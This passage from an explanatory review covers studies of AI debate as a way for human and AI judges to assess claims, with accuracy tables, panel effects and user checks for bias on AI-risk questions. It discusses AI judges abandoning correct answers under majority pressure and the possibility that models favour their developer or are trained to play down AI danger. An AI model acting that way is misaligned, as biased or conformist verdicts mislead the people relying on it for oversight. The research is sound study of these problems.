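| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, and the small difference between them stayed the same.

A single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. When it argued against people's initial answers, 75% of those who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 51% of those who started out right abandoned theirs. Debate seems to help largely by keeping people from abandoning correct answers. People with mainstream views went from a correct answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser.

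*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific subjects and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the debater. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%.

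That 16-point gain probably overstates the true benefit, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. Its accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be due to chance. A true benefit of 7 to 10 points would fit the results of both this study and the one by Rahman and colleagues.

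Debate was less useful to AI judges. These are the results for six models without any assigned beliefs:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debaters' arguments could add little. Gemma, a very small model, ended up doing slightly worse than guessing.

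Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about each subject. Debate often strengthened that belief. When the belief was false, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. A person may also become more convinced after reading both sides, but these models were following instructions, and it isn't clear that a model should give up a belief its user has told it to have.

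In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o judged debates more accurately when it had a persona based on a human participant and the debaters knew that persona. It was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% without a persona. The personas included both mainstream and skeptical views of COVID-19. A partisan persona can evidently bias a model in one task and accompany better judgment in another, so we can't safely use either result to predict how a persona will affect rulings on AI risk.

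### Panels of judges

Using several judges helped more when the judges were people than when they were models. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' separate votes, giving more weight to confident ones, the share of correct group decisions rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve their decisions further.

AI judges tended to give in to the majority. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels that mixed models from different developers did better. On mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11% of the time and corrected a wrong one 28% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas,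 which may explain part of the improvement.

The researchers could calculate these figures only because they knew the right answers. Carro and colleagues also cite a finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody knows whether any debater meets that condition on the chance of an AI catastrophe. A debate could still bring out an overlooked argument, but the judge's greater confidence afterwards would not be evidence of greater accuracy.

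### When the subject is AI

A company that sells AI has a stake in what its model concludes about the dangers of AI, but it could benefit from either a reassuring or an alarming conclusion. A reassuring one could calm customers and regulators, while an alarming one could make the product seem powerful or support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

A known bias doesn't make a judge useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge is right 80% of the time when a danger is small, which suits its developer, and 60% of the time when the danger is large. A user who started out thinking the two equally likely should respond to its verdicts as follows:

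Judge rules that the danger is small: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67% likely to be right

Judge rules that the danger is large: 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% likely to be right

If an AI judge is biased towards its developer, a verdict against the developer's interest is stronger evidence than one in favour of it. An unbiased judge with the same average accuracy would be right 70% of the time whichever way it ruled. Users can weigh the biased judge's verdicts correctly only if they know the direction of the bias and roughly how large it is.

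Forecasts offer some indirect evidence on whether AI companies have trained their models to play down the danger. In the Automated AI Risk Outlook, the median risk estimate for 2050 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was three times the expert panel's, which would be unlikely if such training had succeeded. Anthropic's two models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, also disagreed, and Fable 5.1's estimate was closer to those of OpenAI's models than to Opus 5's. These estimates show no sign that either company's models follow a company position, but two models from each company are too few to rule it out.

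A better test would adapt Pan and colleagues' method. Researchers could write a safety plan, label one copy with one AI company's name and another with a rival's, and ask a model from each company to rate both copies. If each model consistently rated the plan higher under its own developer's name, favouritism would be the likely explanation. The test needs models from both companies because a single model might prefer its developer's copy merely because it considers that company more trustworthy.

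Suspicion of a model can also make people less receptive to sound arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with a mistaken belief about economics discussed it with ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that its training data favoured the opposing party, and one version added information about the politics of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, although it was arguing for the view most economists hold. People who know that a developer has a stake in AI risk may likewise dismiss a sound judgment from its model.

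### Checks for users

Users can test for some of these biases, most simply by asking the opposite question in a new conversation. If a judge gives a 30% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, it should give a 70% chance that AI won't. If it gives 60% instead, the wording alone has moved its estimate by 10 points. When a judge compares two arguments, users can swap their order and disregard any verdict that changes. It also helps to remove authors' names and leave out one's own opinion.

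A second check is to ask models from different developers, without showing them each other's answers, and look for disagreements. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the models share errors.

Users with more time can measure a judge's congeniality effect on disputes that were settled only after the model's training ended. This takes many cases. If a judge is right about 70% of the time, testing it on 100 cases on each side will measure the difference in accuracy only to within about 13 percentage points, and 400 on each side to within about 6.

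Drift towards the first answer is the only one of these problems that users can test for directly on speculative questions, because measuring it doesn't require knowing who is right. They can record a judge's first and final estimates on many questions and check whether high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall. But passing this test doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that never changes its estimates will also show no drift.
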